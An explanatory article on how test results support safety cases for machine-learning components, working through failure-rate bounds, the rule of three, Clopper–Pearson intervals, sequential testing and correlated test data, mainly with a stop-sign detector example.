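# Test evidence for the safety of machine-learning components: how many tests are enough, and how results stay valid

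## How a test result supports a safety claim

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as the object detector in a driverless car or the language model behind a chatbot. Developers who want to use such a component where its errors could hurt people have to give reasons for thinking it safe enough. Most of those reasons are test results showing that the component got nearly all of a large number of inputs right. How strongly these results support the safety claim depends on facts not included in the score, such as where the inputs came from, who had seen them before and what counted as right.

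Safety engineers set out their reasons for considering a system safe in a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Standards for nuclear energy and air-traffic control already require safety cases, and road vehicles are following. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for driverless vehicles, centred on a safety-case approach (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must also ensure that their test environments, including simulators, meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*,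 2026).

### A detector for stop signs

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through a detailed example of a camera component that must not miss stop signs. The component draws boxes around objects in each video frame and labels them. Separate decision software combines many frames before it applies the brakes, so a single missed frame matters little. The component fails if, during an approach to a stop sign, it does not report the sign in enough frames, or early enough, for the car to stop safely. Each approach is a demand, an occasion on which the component has to work, and the failure rate is the probability that the component fails on one demand drawn from its conditions of use.

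The limit is the highest failure rate that the safety requirement allows, and it comes from an analysis of the whole vehicle. Paterson and colleagues start from an acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, set for instance by comparison with a careful and competent human driver, and then account for how many stop signs a car passes over that distance. In an invented example, the analysis allows the camera component one miss in 5,000 miles, because map data will catch most misses. If a car passes 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles, it passes 1,000 in 5,000 miles, so the component may miss one sign in 1,000.

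Neither number means anything without the operational design domain, the conditions for which the designers intend the system: types of road, weather, light, speed. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, gives the exact definition. Every possible input in the domain has some probability of turning up, and the failure rate is the share of that probability that falls on inputs where the component breaks its safety guarantee:

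failure rate = (probability of all inputs in the domain on which the component fails) ÷ (probability of all inputs in the domain)

Suppose nine approaches in ten happen in clear weather, where the component misses one sign in 10,000, and the rest in fog, where it misses one in 100. Its overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109, slightly over the limit of one in 1,000. If the designers take fog out of the domain, the same component has a failure rate of 0.0001, a tenth of the limit.

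Burton adds that nobody can fully characterise these probabilities for something as complex as road traffic, so any measured rate only approximates the rate in use. Testers work from a sample, which may by chance produce unusually few failures. Statistical procedures allow for this by giving an upper bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results. The confidence level is how often the bound would hold if the procedure were repeated many times; at 95%, it would be wrong at most one time in twenty. This accounts only for chance in sampling, so the calculation still returns 95% when half the labels are wrong, even though the figure is then worthless.

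### Why tests carry so much weight

In ordinary safety-critical software, engineers write requirements, programmers turn them into code, and reviewers trace the code back to the requirements. Tests then check code that people already have other reasons to trust. *RBT4DNN* (2025) notes that for aircraft and medical devices, the tests must also trace to requirements. Camera input makes this hard because nobody knows how to state formally what the component should do with it. A single frame of high-definition video has over six million values, and no engineer can write out which combinations of them show a stop sign, so labelled examples take the place of the specification.

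More careful engineering would not fix this, because developers turn to machine learning for exactly those tasks they cannot specify. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes the same shift in aviation, from functions that engineers code from requirements to functions that training infers from data. The industry's standard for it, ED-324, is still a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 on the page of EUROCAE's *WG 114*. Even the partial requirements that exist are scattered across regulations, incident reports and unstated human expectations, a problem that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls the "specification bottleneck".

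The missing specification causes two problems. First, as *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out, testers have no complete rule for telling a right output from a wrong one, which ordinary testing assumes they have. Second, testers lose one way to generalise from a result. A tester who can read the code can try one speed in a range and argue from the code that every other speed in the range takes the same path. But if a neural network correctly labels a photograph of a stop sign, the tester can't conclude that it will also correctly label the same sign with glare on it.

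Mathematical proof fills little of the gap so far. Paterson and colleagues report that formal verification does not yet scale to the size of many industrial networks. What it does prove can also have little to do with driving conditions. Hawkins and colleagues remark that a user learns little about rain from a guarantee against changes of less than 0.06 in pixel values. Tests therefore provide most of the evidence, before release and after every update. Chen's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US road-safety regulator was investigating whether a 2025 software recall had stopped Waymo's robotaxis from running the stop signs of school buses. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at nearly 2,900 and mentions further incidents after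 the fix. The cause may lie in the planning software rather than in sign detection, but in either case someone had to judge from a finite set of trials that the fix worked.

### The verification argument in AMLAS

AMLAS, the University of York's method for building safety cases for learned components, sets out the basis for such a judgement in six stages. Engineers define the component's role in the system, derive its requirements, assemble data, train a model, verify it and deploy it. Each stage produces part of the safety argument and the evidence to support it.

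Developers train and tune models on development data and compare candidates on internal test data. They have no access to the third set, the verification data, which are used to test the model only once the developers consider it fit for release. The verification data are withheld because, as Hawkins and colleagues explain, a developer who knows that a particular image causes a miss can train a model that passes on that image but still misses others like it. This is one form of leakage, the term for any route by which information about the test data reaches development.

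For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues require correct detection in 95% of the frames in which a sign stands within 80 metres. They also cap false detections at 1% per frame, since a car that brakes for an imaginary sign invites a rear-end collision, and allow errors of position up to 1.2 metres. The verification stage then has to show that the component meets each requirement, and for evidence from tests the argument has four separate claims:

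- **The results meet the requirement.** On the test data, the component reaches the figure.
- **The test data are sufficient.** They probe what the requirement is for, in the conditions of use. Ten thousand photographs taken in sunshine would not do for a car that also drives in rain.
- **The test platform resembles the real one.** Developers may train with one software library and install a lighter one in the car, which stores the model's weights at lower resolution. The car then runs a slightly different model from the one they tested, and Paterson and colleagues have the verification tests run again on the car's own hardware.
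- **Verification was independent of development.** A log documents how the verification team kept its data from the developers.

A typical test report shows only that the results meet the requirement. The test could produce the same score even if the data were too easy, the platform was wrong or the developers were familiar with the images.

AMLAS specifies where each claim belongs in the argument but sets no threshold for it. Hawkins and colleagues leave the claim about the platform undeveloped, and Paterson and colleagues list how to justify data requirements from a safety perspective as an open question. AMLAS also depends on the analysis of the whole vehicle having set the right requirements for the component.

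It is meant mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and not for large language models. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to models that learn by trial and reward, while *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) identifies limits in applying existing methods to newer driving models that follow instructions in language. The four claims also apply well to other kinds of model. For a chatbot that must not explain how to make a poison, the claims would be that it refused on the test prompts, that the prompts cover what users will try, that the tested version had the same instructions and tools as the product, and that the developers had not trained it on the prompts. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) is stricter about language models that act on their own.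 It requires an explicit match between the deployment, the test suite and the distribution of inputs, and it allows no evidence to carry over from one deployment to another.

### What happened, and what it means

The claim that test results meet a requirement combines a fact with an interpretation of that fact. In *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal for more rigorous safety cases, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) give the example of an analyst who concludes directly from a report of random tests that a system's failure rate is below some value, at some confidence level. They split this step into two claims. The first is that the system passed N tests. The second interprets that fact as a failure rate, and it needs separate support from a statistical model of testing and reasons to think that the model fits these tests.

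The claim that a system "passed N tests" is flawed because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if its failures are ignored. A detector that misses one stop sign in ten collects 100 passes in about 111 approaches on average, but its chance of 100 passes in a row is about one in 38,000. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore replace "passed N tests" with the more exact claim that the system handled N successive demands without failure and that no other failures were observed. The formula that turns a number of tests into a bound on the failure rate applies only to this more exact claim.

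They also ask whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. One measure they use compares the probability of the evidence if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false. In their example, engineers had thoroughly checked the "test oracle", the scorer that decides whether each test passed, against the previous version of a system. The requirements have changed a little since then, and a scorer that is wrong about the changed requirements would have done just as well in that check. The check is therefore no evidence that the scorer is sound for the new version.

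*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) calls the factual statement a "measured claim" and the interpretation a "useful claim". For the detector, a measured claim might be that version 7 was tested on 3,000 consecutive approaches and the scorer recorded no misses. The useful claim would be that its failure rate on British roads is below one in 1,000.

Few people appear to use the whole Assurance 2.0 method. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named it as a way of gaining confidence. But people can write two claims in place of one without using the rest of the method.

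### Four conditions on the sample

In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (2019), Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues wrote the inference from a test result to a safety claim as an implication: if a measurement on a sample exceeds a target, then the component keeps its safety guarantees across the whole domain with at least the required probability. They name four conditions that make the implication credible.

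A test sample must be able to reveal faults. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to detect pedestrians and found ten internal channels that responded mainly to the lower half of the body. Masking that half in the test images reduced the share of cases in which those channels were active from 80–85% to 5–25%. A test set with many partly hidden pedestrians could fail to reveal this dependence if the hidden part were usually an arm or a shoulder, and a count of misses would not show what caused them. Testers can use the result to decide which images to add, but it gives no failure rate because the experiment measured activity inside the network, not missed pedestrians.

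The sample must also be representative of the domain. Burton and colleagues warn that test data tend to share the biases of the training data, and that a set with realistic proportions may still lack the rare cases that matter most. Adding more of these cases makes the proportions less realistic. For example, AMLAS verification data deliberately over-represent difficult conditions such as fog with a half-hidden sign. This helps find faults, but it means that the raw score does not estimate the failure rate in use.

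The measure has to match the requirement. Suppose testers film 1,000 signs for 40 frames each and score a detector by the share of all 40,000 frames in which it finds the sign. A detector that finds 950 signs in every frame and the other 50 in none scores 95%. A second detector that misses each sign in two of its 40 frames also scores 95%. If the car can tolerate two lost frames per sign, the second detector has no failures, while the first fails on 50 signs in 1,000, which is 50 times the limit of one in 1,000.

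Finally, the result must hold for inputs outside the sample, including those that trigger failures for reasons nobody has thought of. This is the hardest condition to support because the tests contain no examples of those inputs. Burton and colleagues conclude that the size and distribution of a data set limit the performance claims it can support, and they recommend combining several kinds of evidence.

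### From a road to a sentence in a safety case

In practice, whether these conditions hold depends on a series of routine steps. Testers choose which approaches to stop signs to include, and how many. They run a particular version of the component on those approaches, using particular hardware. A scorer, which may be a label, a rule, a person or another model, determines which approaches were failures. Someone records the results, including crashed and repeated runs. Someone else summarises the record in a few figures, and an analyst infers from them that the failure rate is below the limit. Each step relies on the one before. If the scorer passes an approach in which the detector missed the sign, the analyst receives it as a success, and no later calculation can correct the error.

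## How many tests a failure rate requires

Testers can use a short calculation to infer a failure rate from a series of tests with no failures. They can do it before the first test to find out how many tests they need, such as how many approaches to a stop sign. The calculation assumes that every test has the same probability of failing, that results are independent (unlike those from neighbouring video frames), and that the scorer makes no mistakes.

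### The zero-failure rule

Take a component whose true failure rate is exactly the limit, p. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, two tests with probability (1 − p)^2, and n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. Components with higher failure rates are less likely to pass them all, so a plan that seldom lets this borderline component through lets worse ones through even less often. For 95% confidence, the borderline component may have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

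(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so turns the inequality round, gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 0.01 this is −2.9957 ÷ −0.01005 = 298.07, so the testers need 299 tests. If the component passes all of them, they can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than 0.01. The same formula gives the number of tests, all without failure, for other limits and confidence levels:

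| Limit | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 | 88 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 90 | 180 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 917 |
| 0.002 | 1,497 | 2,301 | 4,601 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 9,206 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 92,099 |

The stop-sign detector was allowed to miss at most one sign in 1,000, and its car passed 200 signs per 1,000 miles. Showing with 95% confidence that the detector met this limit would take 2,995 approaches without a miss, or about 15,000 miles of driving.

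When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the formula simplifies to n ≈ 3/p. Conversely, if n tests produce no failures, the upper bound on p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug regulators require it for side effects that never occurred in a trial. After a trial with 1,500 patients, the upper bound for such a side effect is 3/1,500, or one in 500. The same article warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is, which happens when people read the upper bound as an estimate.

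With few tests, the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is somewhat lower than the rule of three's 3/n. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, applies the exact bound to a check in which an evaluator raised no false alarms on 20 independent components. The bound is 0.139, compared with 0.15 from the rule of three. This is below the tolerance of 0.20 fixed beforehand, but it is far from showing that the evaluator never raises a false alarm.

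The number of tests grows in proportion to 1/p, so a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. The permitted error probability matters much less because only its logarithm enters the formula. Reducing it from 5% to 0.01%, a factor of 500, only triples the number of tests. A developer who can run 3,000 tests can therefore have very high confidence in a modest limit, but cannot establish a limit of one in a billion. That limit would take three billion tests and in practice needs other evidence as well.

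Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to language models. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, provided that the prompts count as independent tests from the conditions of use. A developer can learn very little about smaller rates from this result. Suppose an update is meant to have halved the rate from 0.001 to 0.0005. A model at the old rate would give no harmful answers to the 520 prompts 59% of the time, and a model at the new rate 77% of the time, so this result is only slightly more likely if the update worked.

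### When some tests fail

A failure does not make a claim about the failure rate impossible, but it raises the upper bound. The standard method is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. After k failures in n tests, the upper bound is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly 5%. For one failure, the analyst solves

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

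where the first term is the probability of no failure and the other the probability of exactly one. One failure in 299 tests gives a bound of 0.0158, which is too high for a limit of 0.01. To support that limit, the testers would have needed 473 tests with one failure, 628 with two or 773 with three. For quick estimates, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three.

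Software often returns a two-sided 95% interval by default, which splits the 5% error probability between the lower and upper ends. The upper end is therefore a 97.5% bound. An analyst who uses it to show that the failure rate is below 0.01 will require 368 tests without a failure, although a one-sided 95% bound requires only 299.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson bound to decide whether a customer should accept control software that a vendor trained by trial and reward and will not open for inspection. Each test is an episode, a complete run of a simulated task from a freshly drawn starting state. An episode counts as a failure if the software exceeds its safety budget or does not complete the task. Incomplete tasks count because software that gave up immediately would otherwise have a perfect safety record. To show with 90% confidence that the failure rate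 is at most 5%, the bound requires 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. As the number of episodes grows, the observed failure rate can be closer to the limit and still pass. With 100 failures, the bound requires 2,275 episodes, an observed rate of 4.4%.

One of their results shows why the observed rate alone is not enough. A controller for a simulated car failed in 4.60% of 10,000 episodes, under the limit of 5%, but they rejected it because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.10%. The bound was this high partly because they wanted 90% confidence across nine settings of sensor and motor noise together, so they allowed each setting an error probability of only 10% ÷ 9, or about 1.1%. For a single setting, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the controller would have passed. Testers who try several candidates on the same data need a similar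 correction.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, work through an example with a much higher confidence level, 99.99%. The component recognises stop signs on German roads, and the limit on its failure rate is 0.002. A miss counts as a safety-related failure only if the component does not warn that it may be wrong. They calculate that the component must have fewer than 149 such failures in 100,000 representative images that all show stop signs (an exact calculation just allows 149 as well). A component exactly at the limit would have 200 on average, so the requirement leaves a margin of about 50 failures to allow for chance.

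For the same limit and confidence level, the zero-failure rule requires only 4,601 images. But a component with a true rate of 0.001, half the limit, has only a 1% chance of passing that test. In the larger test, it would miss about 100 signs and almost certainly pass.

### What a strict plan costs a good component

A test plan can pass a component whose failure rate is over the limit, and the confidence level controls how often that happens. It can also reject a component whose rate is well within the limit. The plan's power is the probability that it passes such a component, and a high confidence level does not ensure high power.

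The plan that requires 299 tests with no failures has a failure-rate limit of 0.01. A component with a true failure rate of 0.005, half the limit, passes with a probability of only 0.995^299, or 22%. The probability of passing rises to 74% for a component with a rate of 0.001 and 97% for one with a rate of 0.0001.

Plans that allow some failures do better. Each plan in this table lets a borderline component through at most 5% of the time:

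| Failures allowed | Tests | Passes if the true rate is 0.005 | Passes if the true rate is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |
| 17 | about 2,550 | 90% | nearly 100% |

In a short test, luck has a large effect on the observed failure rate. To reject borderline components that happen to do well, testers have to require an observed rate far below the limit, and with 299 tests only zero failures is low enough. In a longer test the observed rate stays closer to the true one, so testers can allow some failures and still reject borderline components. Allowing 17 failures in over eight times as many tests protects users just as well as allowing none in 299.

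The number of tests to run thus depends on how good the developers think their component is. If results on internal test data suggest a failure rate near 0.0001, 299 tests are sensible for a limit of 0.01. If they suggest 0.005, the developers should plan for thousands of tests or improve the component first. They have to set the number of tests and the number of permitted failures before the final test, because the test gives no guarantee if they choose how many failures to permit after seeing the results.

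There can also be non-statistical reasons for allowing no failures. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe discussions about software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Tests had to show with 99% confidence that the failure rate was no higher than one in 1,000 demands, which requires 4,603 demands with no failures or 6,636 with one. But the regulator would not have accepted even one failure, because it would not license software with a known fault. That policy is harder to apply to a camera component, which will always miss some signs.

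### What a confidence level does not mean

A 95% confidence level describes how the test plan performs over many uses, not the probability that a component which has passed is within the limit. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* calls this confusion the "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy". The procedure has a known chance of producing a bound that holds, but once a test has produced a particular bound, that bound either holds or does not, and the theory gives no probability for it. The mistake is common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of empirical studies, reports that a high proportion of respondents overstated how certain an interval was to contain the true value.

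The difference can be large. Suppose 1,000 detectors go through the 299-test plan, and 950 have failure rates just over the limit of 0.01 while 50 have a rate of 0.0001. About 47 of the 950 and 49 of the 50 will pass. Almost half of the detectors that passed at 95% confidence are then over the limit, even though the plan rejected 95% of the detectors that were over it, as designed.

To state a probability for a particular component, an analyst needs a prior, which is a judgment made before the test about how likely different failure rates are. Littlewood and Wright assume that every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the reactor software then handles 4,602 demands without failure, there is a 99% probability that its failure rate is below 0.001. The ordinary calculation requires one more demand.

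Even this does not mean that the software is 99% certain to work when needed. Littlewood and Wright consider it dangerously misleading to treat the rate as if it were known to be 0.001, because the remaining 1% of probability covers every rate up to 1. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) gives figures for the same prior. After 4,602 clean demands, the probability of at least one failure is about 1% in the next 46 demands, 10% in the next 500 and 18% in the next 1,000. To find the probability that a system will get through the year without failing, an operator has to calculate it directly, using the number of demands expected in that year.

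### Why the usual error bar disappears

Many evaluations of language models report an error bar from the normal approximation, which rests on the central limit theorem. If q is the share of tests that failed, the 95% interval is

q ± 1.96 × √(q × (1 − q) ÷ n)

When no test fails, q and everything under the root are 0, so the interval runs from 0 to 0, as if the tests had proved that the component never fails. After 20 tests without a failure, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure rate is still 14%.

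Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using the central limit theorem (CLT) approximation for small evaluations, which are increasingly common because expert questions are expensive. They simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, setting the true accuracy in each so they could check whether the interval contained it. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. On a real 20-question test of tool use, some intervals had zero width and others extended past 100%.

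They consider the approximation acceptable for benchmarks with thousands of questions. Thousands of tests may not be enough for rare failures. A component with a failure rate of 0.0001 has a 37% chance of passing 10,000 tests in a row. If it does, the error bar has zero width, as it would after 20 passes in a row.

Bowyer and colleagues also advise against Clopper–Pearson, because its intervals are wider on average than they need to be. They prefer the Wilson interval, a corrected form of the normal approximation, or a Bayesian interval. GS and colleagues choose Clopper–Pearson because its guarantee holds at every true failure rate and every number of tests. Clopper–Pearson is the better choice for a safety limit. Under a one-sided 95% Wilson bound, 268 tests without a failure are enough to support a limit of 0.01, but a component with a failure rate of exactly 0.01 passes all 268 tests 6.8%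 of the time, rather than the intended 5% at most. Wilson did well in the simulations because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies evenly from 0 to 100%, and so averaged over many models for which the interval was wide enough. A safety case concerns one component with a failure rate close to zero, where the Wilson bound is too optimistic.

### Stopping when the results look good

All these calculations assume that testers fixed the number of tests in advance. Testers can safely stop a zero-failure test at the first failure, because stopping then never lets a component pass. The calculations no longer hold if testers give the component more chances to pass after it fails.

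GS and colleagues suggest saving effort by adding episodes only while a pass still looks feasible, but the bound they use does not allow for this. Suppose the failure-rate limit is 0.01. Testers run 299 tests and accept the component if none fail. Otherwise they continue to a total of 473 tests and allow one failure, then to 628 and allow two, then to 773 and allow three. Each plan alone would pass a component exactly at the limit at most 5% of the time. With four chances, its probability of passing rises from 5.0% after the first to 7.6%, 9.3% and finally 10.7%. If testers keep extending the test this way indefinitely, the component is certain to pass eventually.

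The same problem arises wherever people check results as they come in. Johari and Pekelis (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, call ordinary intervals "wholly unreliable" for companies that compare two versions of a website and act on the results while the comparison is running. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports a simulated survey in which nothing had any effect. Running an ordinary test after every ten respondents, from 100 up to 2,500, produced far more false positives than the nominal 5%. Roboticists are also tempted to add trials and test again when a comparison of two controllers is inconclusive, since they may manage only 10 to 60 trials on a physical robot. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that doing so invalidates the result.

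Fixing a fault and restarting the test is a less obvious way of giving a system extra chances to pass, even if the repaired system must repeat the whole test with no credit for its earlier successes. Littlewood and Wright observe that a system which takes the same test often enough will eventually pass, even if nobody has repaired anything. A component whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a better than even chance of passing the 299-test plan at least once in 14 attempts.

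They propose to keep counting instead. With their prior, one failure raises the total from 4,602 demands to 6,635, whenever it occurs. If the reactor software fails on demand 1,000, it must then handle another 5,635 without failure, over a thousand more than the original test required. If it fails only on the last of the original 4,602 demands, 2,033 more are enough. Their rule is stricter than starting over when the failure comes early and more lenient when it comes late.

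It also assumes that the repair did not make the software worse. That assumption is weak for a neural network, because retraining it to correct one miss also changes the weights that produce its other answers. A cautious tester could drop the earlier successes and keep only the failure. The calculation is then the same as if the first demand had failed, and it requires 6,634 further demands.

This rule does not provide the ordinary guarantee, because the system still gets repeated chances to pass. If the repair changes nothing, a system at the limit passes at the first or second stage about 1.6% of the time, not 1%. Littlewood and Wright can accept this because their 99% is a degree of belief, which depends on the prior and the results but not on why the testers stopped. How widely that defence applies is disputed. According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of ten years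 of statistical reform, recent work showed that the Bayes factor, a common Bayesian measure of evidence, is unaffected by the stopping rule only under specific conditions on the prior and the hypotheses.

### Tests that can stop at any time

Sequential tests allow for repeated looks from the start. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain them as bets. A tester starts with one unit of money and bets against the hypothesis that the failure rate is at the limit of 0.01, expecting it to be about 0.001. Each result multiplies the money by its probability at 0.001 divided by its probability at 0.01:

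- a pass multiplies it by 0.999 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.0091;
- a failure multiplies it by 0.001 ÷ 0.01, or 0.1.

If the true rate is 0.01, the average factor is 0.99 × 1.0091 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, so the game is fair. If the rate is higher, the tester loses on average. A player in a fair game has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever turning one unit into 20. The tester can therefore check the results after every test and stop as soon as the money reaches 20, with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.01.

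Reaching 20 takes 332 tests if there are no failures, 33 more than the fixed plan. With one failure it takes 587, compared with 473 for a plan that allowed one failure from the start. In exchange, testing can continue until a good component passes. A component with a true failure rate of 0.001 always reaches 20 eventually, after about 445 tests on average, but it would fail the 299-test plan 26% of the time.

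The tester has to choose each bet before seeing the result, and can choose badly. If the component's true failure rate is 0.005, a tester who bets on 0.001 tends to lose money, because each failure loses nine tenths of it. If the tester bets on 0.005 instead, each failure halves the money and each passed test adds about 0.5%. The component then passes after about 1,940 tests on average, although some runs take much longer. The fixed plan with 90% power needed about 2,550.

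Anytime-valid bounds apply the same idea to estimates. They give an upper bound after every test, and with 95% probability all of these bounds hold at once, so it makes no difference when the testers stop. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such a bound for the rate at which a language model breaks a rule. After n answers, it adds a margin to the observed rate:

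margin = √(ln(2 × log₂(2n) ÷ 0.05) ÷ (2n))

The procedure stops as soon as the observed rate plus the margin is no higher than the limit, or the observed rate minus the margin is above it. For a limit of 0.01, this takes about 32,300 tests even if the model never breaks the rule. Most of the extra tests are due to the margin rather than to early stopping. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any measurement between 0 and 1 and doesn't take into account that failures are rare. It would require 14,979 clean tests even if the number of tests were fixed. A simpler formula in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which divides the permitted error among all possible stopping points, would require about 139,000. For rare failures, testers are much better off with a bet that uses the exact probabilities.

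A test with a small sample budget may be unable to stop early. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) samples an AI agent's answer to the same query several times to find the most common one. With a maximum of 20 samples per query, its anytime-valid rule never stopped early, even when all the answers agreed.

Sequential tests have reduced the number of trials needed in robotics, where each trial is slow. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that comparing robot controllers took 25–35% fewer trials with sequential tests than with fixed-size tests. The method of Snyder and colleagues needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. Testers must set a maximum number of trials beforehand, and the result is inconclusive if the evidence is still weak when they reach it.

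Testers can reduce the number of tests by more when they can read the code. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines sampling with automated reasoning about a program's branches. When the reasoning establishes how the program behaves on a whole region of inputs, the tool skips that region and concentrates its tests on the rest. For programs whose rare failures lie in a few regions, it reaches the same interval with up to a hundred times fewer runs, and the interval is valid no matter when the tool stops. But the tool needs branches that a solver can analyse, and a neural network that recognises stop signs has no such branches dividing up the possible images.

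## What counts as one independent test

The zero-failure rule applies to independent results, but most test data come in groups of similar results. A camera that records ten frames a second produces 1,000 frames in under two minutes, all from one street in one light, perhaps with a single stop sign. If low sun causes the detector to miss the sign in one frame, it will almost certainly miss it in the next, and if the detector finds the sign in the first frame, the second adds little evidence. The independent unit, which counts as one test because its result does not depend on the others, is therefore closer to a drive than to a frame.

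### How much a group of results is worth

Statisticians measure the resemblance within groups by the intraclass correlation, r. It is 0 if results from the same group are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 if all results in a group always agree. For m independent results, each with variance σ², the average has variance σ²/m. For m results from the same group it has variance

σ²/m × (1 + (m − 1) × r)

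because each result varies together with the other m − 1. Dividing the total number of results, n, by the extra factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent results that would estimate the failure rate equally well:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

One public collection of driving recordings, nuScenes, serves as test data in a study of a car detector by Patel and Jung (2026), *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*. Its validation set has 6,019 frames from 150 scenes of about 20 seconds, or 40 frames per scene. At r = 0.2, the extra factor is 1 + 39.1 × 0.2 = 8.8, so the frames are worth about 680 independent ones. The table gives the effective size for other correlations, and the upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, for a component that failed in none of the frames:

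| Correlation within a scene | Effective number of frames | Upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,019 | 0.05% |
| 0.05 | about 2,040 | 0.15% |
| 0.2 | about 680 | 0.44% |
| 0.5 | about 290 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 150 | 2.0% |

More frames from the same scenes would hardly help, because the effective size cannot exceed the number of groups divided by r, which here is 150 ÷ 0.2 = 750. Twice as many scenes would double the effective size.

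The bounds come from putting the effective size into the zero-failure rule, a slightly conservative approximation. Estimating r is harder, because it describes how failures cluster and a record with no failures contains no information about that. Testers can estimate r from earlier versions that did fail, but a new version may fail in other ways. Without such evidence, the safe assumption is r = 1, which means counting each scene as one test.

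The correlation is hard to guess because it differs widely between data sets. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares the standard errors of language-model scores with and without allowing for groups of related questions. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the questions were worth only about 1,000 independent ones. For MGSM, which poses each of 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled. For RACE-H, another reading test with several questions per passage, it rose by only about 10%.

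### One data set, counted in frames and in recordings

Patel and Jung's detector finds cars in the point clouds of a laser scanner. It combines four PointPillars neural networks, trained from different random starting points, and draws a box wherever at least three of them detect the same car. Two indicators measure how uncertain each box is. One rises as the networks' estimates of the box's position and size diverge, and the other rises as their confidence that a car is there falls. The system rejects any box whose indicator exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to the software that plans the vehicle's own path. The performance target limits the share of accepted boxes in a frame that are wrong, averaged over frames.

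A threshold selected on recordings from clear weather carries a statistical guarantee only for clear weather. However, ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to evaluate how a system responds to conditions that could trigger hazardous behaviour, which may include rain. Patel and Jung therefore selected thresholds in one condition and tested them unchanged in another. They did this in both directions between near and far objects, clear weather and rain, and the nuScenes and KITTI collections. A separate detector was trained for each collection, so the change of collection was a control and not a realistic change of surroundings.

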